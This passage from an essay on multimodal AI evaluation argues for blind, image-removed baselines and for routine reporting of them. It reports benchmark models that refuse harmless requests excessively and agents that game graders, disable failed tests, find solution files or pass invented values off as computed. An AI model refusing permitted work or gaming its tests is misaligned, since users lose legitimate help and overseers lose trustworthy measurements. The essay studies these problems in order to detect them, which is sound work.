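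Text-only training did much better on a newer model, Qwen2-VL-7B. It raised the VLSBench safety rate from 13.8% to 67.4%, compared with 78.4% for training with images. The model may have learned caution that carried over to images, or it may simply refuse and warn more often. VLSBench results can't show which explanation is right because the benchmark contains no harmless pairs.

VLSBench also doesn't establish that a model needs the *text*. Many of its images show something risky, such as a weapon, so a model could score well by warning about the image whatever the question was. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes an older benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, as one where the text is usually harmless or indirect and the harmful content is in the image.

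Hu and colleagues ran two explicit-content detectors on the VLSBench images, and neither flagged any. This is weak evidence that the images are harmless on their own, since such detectors mainly detect sexual content. A better check would pair each image with a neutral question and count how often the model still refuses or warns.

### Labelling the image, the text and the pair

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple presented at the ICLR conference, is more systematic. It contains 8,187 pairs of real photographs and text. People labelled the image, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" content touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, as a history question might.

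They then asked 17 models to label the combinations, and published a breakdown for five of them. These five were right about 90% of the time when the image, the text and the combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when a safe image and a safe text became unsafe together. Random guessing among three labels would be right 33% of the time, so the weakest model did worse than chance, presumably because it often labelled these pairs safe.

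The published annotation counts imply that the lower range is based on only about 40 of the 8,187 pairs. With 40 items, a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval of about 25% to 55%. The drop from 90% is too large to be due to chance, but the differences between the five models could well be due to chance.

The researchers also ran the models on the image alone and the text alone. Each of these inputs has its own correct label, so the runs aren't ablations in the usual sense. For example, a photograph of a rooftop is safe even if the full request isn't. The runs do help show where a model goes wrong. In 34% of the errors on combinations, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly, so failing to understand the separate parts can't explain those errors. Some of them may be confusions between "safe" and "borderline", though, which matter less than a missed danger.

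### Refusal that looks like understanding

To compare all 17 models, Palaskar and colleagues used only two labels, safe and unsafe, and counted borderline pairs as safe. They also ran the models on VLSBench, where every pair is unsafe. The first and last rows of this table are calculated from the make-up of the two benchmarks.

| Model or rule | Correct on VLSBench | Correct on VLSU |
|---|---|---|
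| Call everything unsafe | 100% | 33% |
| Phi-3.5V | 90.8% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.1V | 72.5% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 68.5% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.4% | 81.6% |
| o1 | 19.1% | 83.0% |
| Call everything safe | 0% | 67% |

The models that scored highest on VLSBench scored lowest on VLSU. GLM-4.1V scored 40.8% on VLSU, close to what it would get by labeling everything unsafe, so its high VLSBench score is poor evidence that it interpreted the images and text together.

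The best F1 score, which penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, is 95.2% on VLSBench and 74.6% on VLSU. These scores aren't comparable, because calling everything unsafe would score 100% on VLSBench and only 49% on VLSU. This weakens Palaskar and colleagues' argument that the lower score shows VLSU is harder than earlier benchmarks. The human score of 91.0% on VLSU is better evidence that the models had room to improve.

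A model's refusal rate also depends on its instructions. When the instructions stressed harmlessness, Gemini 1.5 refused 90.8% of unsafe requests, but also 62.4% of borderline ones and 34.7% of safe ones. When they stressed helpfulness, the rates fell to 53.9%, 10.4% and 4.6%. Reporting only the 90.8% would make the model look much better at recognising danger than it was.

Matched harmless items expose this problem. According to *SafeRI* (2026), MSSBench has 1,960 pairs, half with a safe visual context and half with an unsafe one, so refusing everything is wrong for half of them. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) introduces a benchmark whose harmful pairs have harmless counterparts. Models tested on it reliably identified what was in the image and the text, but their answers changed too little when an edit reversed the correct label.

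### Putting the image into words

If a safety benchmark has no leaks, a blind run is hard to interpret because removing the image also removes the danger. The barbecue example shows this problem and a different baseline that avoids it.

| Run | What the model gets | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | The photograph and "Would this keep my bedroom warm overnight?" | Warn about carbon monoxide |
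| Blind | "Would this keep my bedroom warm overnight?" | Ask what "this" is |
| Text-equivalent | "Would a charcoal barbecue keep my bedroom warm overnight?" | Warn about carbon monoxide |

When a model refuses a request without the image, the refusal is either a false alarm or a response to the missing image, but the usual scoring counts it as safe. Hu and colleagues removed the images from 200 VLSBench items, and Qwen2-VL-7B's safety rate rose from 16.0% to 29.5%. Its refusal rate rose from 1.0% to 19.5%, even though the requests were harmless without the images.

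The text-equivalent baseline puts the image's information into the text instead of removing it. This changes the form of the input but not the danger or the right response. If a model misses the danger in both forms, it lacks the relevant knowledge or caution. If it gives a warning only when the danger is described in words, it has trouble reading the image or connecting it to the question.

Liu and colleagues used Gemini to rewrite each image and question as one sentence with the same intent. They tested 16 models on the image version and reported scores on the text version for 13. Twelve of the 13 were less safe with the image, though two of the drops, of 0.2 and 1.2 points, are too small to mean much with 1,087 items. The median change was a drop of 8.3 points, and the largest drop was 13.8 points, for Ovis2.5-9B. MiniCPM-4.5 was 4.7 points safer with the image.

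On average, the 13 models failed on 49% of the items with images and on 42% of the text versions. So most of the failures would probably remain if the models handled images as well as they handle text.

The 7-point difference may be inflated. For some of the items, Liu and colleagues kept a request only if Qwen2.5-VL-7B had given an unsafe or doubtful response to the version with the image. They didn't filter on responses to the text version, so the selection favours items that are hard with images. Gemini's sentences may also make the danger plainer than the photographs do, because a model that reads the word "charcoal" doesn't have to recognise charcoal in a photograph.

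A general caption is a weaker substitute. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a study of safety in daily life, found that replacing images with captions didn't help two models and improved a third by only about 5%. The paper attributes this to small visual details that captions tend to miss.

Liu and colleagues also tested 296 harmless requests that sound alarming without their image, such as a question about a violent mission in a video game. The last column of this table is the safety rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on these harmless ones. A model that refused everything would score zero.

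| Model | Safe response to harmful pairs | Normal answer to harmless pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.3% | 63.1% | 33.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 93.4% | 60.0 points |
| Ovis2.5-9B | 36.2% | 90.0% | 26.2 points |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the best safety score of the 16 models, but it also refused more harmless requests than any other. Gemini 3 Pro was almost as safe and refused far fewer harmless requests, so it was much better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. The two sets of requests cover different subjects, so comparing a model's responses to them is only a rough guide to this ability.

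The paper also reports that models refused more harmless requests with images than with equivalent text. That result is less certain, because several of the scores behind it don't match the paper's main results.

### Judges and generated images

Automatic judges are accurate enough to detect the larger differences in scores. For 200 of GPT-4o's responses to VLSBench, the judge rated 18.5% as safe and people rated 23% as safe. For 200 responses from Llama 3.2, the figures were 25% and 22%. Errors this large could change the order of models with similar scores, but they are unlikely to explain the 13-point advantage LLaVA gained on VLSBench when its training included images.

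But agreement with people doesn't make the benchmark's definition of "unsafe" right. One VLSBench item pairs an image of a llama resting in a field with a question about how to make it "react with a strong response". Suggesting a sudden noise counted as unsafe, while declining because the llama might become distressed counted as safe. Many users would find that refusal excessive. Items like this reward caution more than they test whether a model recognises serious danger.

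About 63% of the images in VLSBench and nearly half of those in the safety part of CSR-Bench are generated. An image generated from a written description may make the risky object unusually prominent, whereas in an ordinary photograph it might be small or partly hidden. Models could then find the danger more easily than in real use. VLSU avoids this by using photographs from the web.

AI models also helped decide which items belonged in these benchmarks. Liu and colleagues point out that this is circular, because a model can't reliably judge whether an item requires combining image and text if it can't combine them itself. They had people check the items too, and on a sample of 100 safety items, the people agreed with the intended label 96% of the time.

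## Should developers report these baselines routinely?

Developers should report a modality-ablated baseline whenever they use a score as evidence that a model can work with an image, a video or an environment. In other cases, a line explaining why they didn't run one is enough. Most existing standards don't call for these baselines, although several call for evidence that an evaluation is valid.

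### How a shortcut can mislead a decision

A shortcut can make a dangerous capability look greater than it is, or make a model look safer than it is.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory experiments from photographs. The test has 400 questions, each with a photograph and four answer options. Experts average 60%, and the developer will add safeguards if the model reaches that score. The model scores 68% with the photographs and 62% without them. It keeps 86% of its above-chance accuracy without the photographs, so the result is poor evidence that it can interpret them. The developer can run the model on the answer options alone to find out whether the result is also a false alarm.

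| Source of the blind score | With photographs | Without photographs | Options only | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues in the options | 68% | 62% | 57% | Rewrite the options, then retest the model and the experts |
| Knowledge of the subject | 68% | 62% | 27% | Keep the safeguards and correct the description of the test |

If the options-only score is 57%, the model gets most of its marks without reading the questions. If the developer rewrites the options and the model then scores 44% and the experts 52%, the original result was a false alarm. The experts have to retake the test because they may have used the same clues in the original options. For the same reason, the developer can't subtract the points due to clues from the model's score and compare the rest with the old threshold.

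A high options-only score is a reason to retest before dropping the safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' results on hazardous biology suggest that a model with real knowledge can sometimes tell which option is true without seeing the question.

If the options-only score is 27%, the model probably knows enough to troubleshoot from a written description, and someone who wanted to misuse it could describe the failed experiment in words. The risk then remains even though the blind score shows that the test is mislabeled.

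Faulty grading can cause false alarms too. Zhu and colleagues found an example in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in web applications. For one kind of attack, the grader checked the database log for a particular command. An agent could pass by putting that command anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran. This flaw overstated the agents' performance by about 33 percentage points.

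An overall score can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it responds safely to at least 95% of 500 harmful image-text pairs. In 450 of them, the text alone reveals the danger, and the model responds safely to 447. In the other 50, the danger appears only when the image and text are combined, and the model responds safely to 30. The total is 477 out of 500, or 95.4%, so the model passes. Yet it fails on 40% of the pairs that require combining image and text, which is what a multimodal safety evaluation is meant to test. Even with only 50 such pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the model's safety rate on them is about 46% to 74%, far below the release threshold.

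How much a shortcut matters also depends on how the developer uses the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. In one of its example answers, a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, while a higher score only calls for more testing. Text shortcuts usually raise scores, so they do little to weaken the evidence from a low score. A blind baseline is most useful when a developer treats a high score as proof of a capability or safety.

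### Reasons to make it routine

Asadi and colleagues argue that modality ablation should become "a standard diagnostic in any multimodal evaluation workflow", much as engineers test software by disabling parts of it. They also consider the vision gap a better measure of visual understanding than the full-input score.

Running these baselines on a set of questions adds little cost. The older version of the Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, only some of which have images. Even if all 322 did, running each one three times in mirage mode and three times in guess mode would take 1,932 replies. The questions, answer key and scoring code already exist, and text alone costs less to process than text with images.

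Readers often can't find out a model's blind score unless the developer publishes it. Anyone can rerun a public benchmark without its images, but developers keep many questions about dangerous capabilities private, for good reasons. They may also test versions of a model that they never release.

Routine reporting would also limit selective reporting. A developer has a reason to publish a blind score that makes an alarming capability result look less serious, and to leave out one that undermines a good safety result. McCaslin and colleagues similarly think that routinely reporting ablations of any kind could discourage "cherry-picking". A developer that decides which baselines to publish before seeing the results has much less room to choose the convenient ones.

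A blind run also shows what a model does when an image goes missing in ordinary use. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they hadn't attached, repeating each request 200 times. The model sometimes called the absent image normal or gave no diagnosis, but more often it reported a disease. Some of these diseases, such as a heart attack or melanoma, would need urgent follow-up. A hospital would want to know this before relying on software that might fail to upload a scan, whatever the model's benchmark score.

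### Objections

Some tasks make no sense without the input. A model can't transcribe a handwritten page it hasn't received, so a blind score of zero on such a test is almost uninformative. In a safety test whose text is harmless, removing the image also removes the danger. These are good reasons not to require the same ablation everywhere, but a developer can still mark the baseline "not applicable" and explain why, or use a better comparison, such as replacing the image with one from another item or with a written description.

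Cost is a more serious problem for agents, which may work for hours on each task. Repeating every run without the screen could cost as much as the original evaluation. But a do-nothing agent costs almost nothing to run, and developers can try the more expensive ablations on a random sample of tasks.

Saved records can supply some of the missing evidence. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) presents four checks on an agent's recorded score, three of which need no new runs. One of the three checks whether each value in a correct answer appeared in a command's output, a file the agent read or text the agent typed. If the agent neither computed nor read the value, it may have remembered or guessed it. This is a rough substitute for removing the environment, but it can miss cases because an agent can pass an invented value through a script and make it look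 computed.

Sediqin and colleagues applied the checks to five agent configurations on 108 professional tasks, and all five had some passes with no traceable computation. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four checks. A pass could also fail a check because its result changed between repeated runs or because the grader couldn't be rerun on the saved files, so the other 65 weren't necessarily undeserved. The repeated runs were the most demanding part, at five per task, or 540 for one agent on all 108 tasks.

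Refusals can make a blind score hard to interpret, especially on hazardous questions. A model may refuse because the image is missing, because the subject is dangerous, or both. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators have no robust way to avoid unintended refusals and advises them to examine the logs. A developer can also test a version of the model with fewer safeguards, both with and without the image. If many refusals remain, the developer should report how many and call the baseline inconclusive, which is still more informative than omitting it.

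A good result could also give readers too much confidence. A blind score near chance doesn't rule out wrong official answers, shortcuts that combine text and image, or a test with little connection to the real risk. If developers start to treat a low blind score as a mark of quality, benchmark designers may filter for it and keep questions that models can answer from the image alone. Publishing a second baseline, with the image but not the question, would help. The objection about overconfidence is harder to answer than the others, because careful wording won't stop every reader from treating a low blind score as proof of a good test. McCaslin and colleagues face the same problem with their standard, and warn that a report can meet it even if the evaluations it describes are highly flawed.

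Finally, publishing results for each item can leak a private test. A list of the questions a model answered correctly without the image would show other developers which ones contain giveaways, and the wording of some questions may itself be hazardous. But readers can check the vision gap without seeing the items. For a single run, they need only four totals: the number of questions the model got right in both conditions, only with the image, only without it, and in neither. From these, they can calculate both scores, the gap and its paired confidence interval. If someone needs to inspect the questions, the developer can show them to an outside evaluator.

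### What existing standards ask for

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist by Zhu and colleagues contains the clearest request for developers to report these baselines. Its reporting items include the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing, but not other ablated baselines, such as hiding the screen from an agent that is supposed to use it. The software benchmark SWE-Lancer got no point for the trivial-agent item because its developers had reported no such result. None of the ten benchmarks that the researchers assessed met every reporting item.

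STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, requires developers to disclose whether they ran ablations but doesn't require a modality-ablated baseline. One of its 28 criteria covers ablations and other alternative test conditions. To meet the minimum, a developer must either give the results of major, safety-relevant variations or state that it ran none. A developer that ran no ablations can get full credit if it explains why. The examples of suitable variations are different levels of safeguards and different access to tools. A developer could therefore meet the criterion by reporting scores on a figure-reading test with and without tools, even if it never ran the test without the figures.

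Under another, more relevant criterion, a developer gets full credit only if it mentions any major limitation in how well an evaluation represents the threat. A high blind score on a test of reading laboratory images would be such a limitation, but only a developer that had run the test blind would know about it.

Outsiders can use the STREAM standard to assess published reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) did with three reports from spring 2025. Adding "input modality" to STREAM's examples of ablations would be a small change, and these assessments would then show which developers had run a modality-ablated baseline.

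Companies can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network, an appendix to the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result reflects what happened in the test and not a flaw in its setup. External validity means that the result carries over to real conditions. Going by that summary, the Code implies that image tests should have a blind baseline but doesn't require one, and a developer could argue that other evidence of validity is enough. A blind score also bears most directly on construct validity, which is not one of the three terms.

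The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as covering how to choose benchmarks, run evaluations, and analyse and report results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the individual practices, which include selecting benchmarks that fit the evaluator's objective, analysing how sensitive results are to the set-up, considering item-level results and qualifying the claims in a report.

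A blind baseline would fit under sensitivity analysis or qualified claims, but neither description mentions removing an image or another input, so the draft seems to imply such baselines without naming them. The Princeton researchers want NIST to add tests that reword the prompt, change the data format or introduce technical faults. These tests would show whether an agent is reliable, but not whether it needs the input a benchmark claims to test.

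In July 2026, the International Network published guidance for outside evaluators that builds on the NIST draft. It advises measuring the parts of a skill separately, or at least keeping one part from distorting the measurement of another. For a test of reading medical scans, that implies separating medical knowledge from vision. But the guidance's examples of models exploiting loopholes are searching for answers online, disabling failed tests and finding solution files, none of which involves a missing input.

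Bean and colleagues also imply such baselines when they advise benchmark designers to measure the phenomenon and nothing else. They based this advice, and a checklist for designers, on a review of 445 papers selected from more than 46,000 at six leading conferences. But the advice is for people who build benchmarks, and a developer running an existing one could reasonably assume that the designers had already done the checks. Often they haven't, or they did them with older models.

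### When developers should report a baseline

Requiring developers to always run a modality-ablated baseline would be simple and would leave them little room to pick convenient results. But it would waste effort on tests such as transcription and fill reports with numbers that support no conclusion.

A better rule is to require a baseline when a claim names a modality. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) supports this approach, arguing that evaluators should first state their claim and then collect the evidence most relevant to it. For example, a developer who claims that a model can interpret laboratory photographs should report a blind score. A claim that the model knows virology may not require one, even if some of the questions have images, because a correct answer from the text is still evidence of knowledge. An options-only score would be more useful for that claim.

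Developers could avoid this rule through how they word their claims. A company could call a test "multimodal virology" in a table and let readers conclude that the model can read images, without saying so. The rule should therefore cover test names as well as explicit claims, and any safety decision that depends on the model using the input.

Under the most limited rule, developers would run a baseline only when an outside evaluator asked for one. This suits private questions and expensive agent tasks, and an evaluator with access can check whether the developer removed the input properly. But the public may never see the result, and an evaluator with little time or money may not ask. McCaslin and colleagues offer a partial solution for sensitive details in general, in which the developer shares them with an independent body that publishes a statement about them.

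Evaluators can also hold the test data themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new programme whose test data models do not see in advance. It will begin with models that process images and text. Such a programme could add a blind run and publish the total score without revealing any questions.

Every evaluation report should state whether the developer ran a modality-ablated baseline and, if not, why. Developers should have to run one when a test is named for a modality, or when a claim or safety decision depends on that modality. If the test is private, they should publish the overall scores and let an outside evaluator see the items.

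### A minimal report

The report can fit in a short table. This one is for the hypothetical laboratory test, in the case where the model relies on its knowledge of the subject. For simplicity, it assumes one run in each condition.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model can troubleshoot experiments from photographs |
| Items | 400 four-option questions, all with a photograph |
| Input removed | Photograph deleted, with the question and options unchanged |
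| Model and settings | Same version, safeguards, tools and reasoning setting in both conditions |
| Full-input score | 68% |
| Blind score | 62% in mirage mode, 59% in guess mode |
| Chance score | 25% |
| Vision gap | 6 points (95% interval 1 to 11) |
| Retention | 0.86 (95% interval 0.76 to 0.96) |
| Paired totals | Right in both 214, only with the photograph 58, only without it 34, in neither 94 |
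| Refusals | None with photographs, 4 without, counted as wrong |
| Options-only score | 27% |
| Effect on the conclusion | Safeguards stay, but the score is weak evidence of skill with photographs |

The last field matters most because it makes the developer explain what the baseline changes. Without it, a company could publish a blind score of 62% in an appendix and still cite the result in the summary as evidence of visual skill.

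A developer who runs the evaluation several times should also publish the number of runs and the standard deviation of the differences between conditions, because readers cannot check the intervals from the four totals alone.

For an agent, the developer can report the do-nothing score instead of the blind score, and add a run without the screen if the claim is about using a screen. A multimodal safety test needs separate scores for pairs whose text reveals the danger and pairs whose text doesn't, as well as the refusal rate on harmless requests. In the example with 500 pairs, the model would score 99.3% on the first group and 60% on the second, a serious weakness that the 95.4% total obscures.
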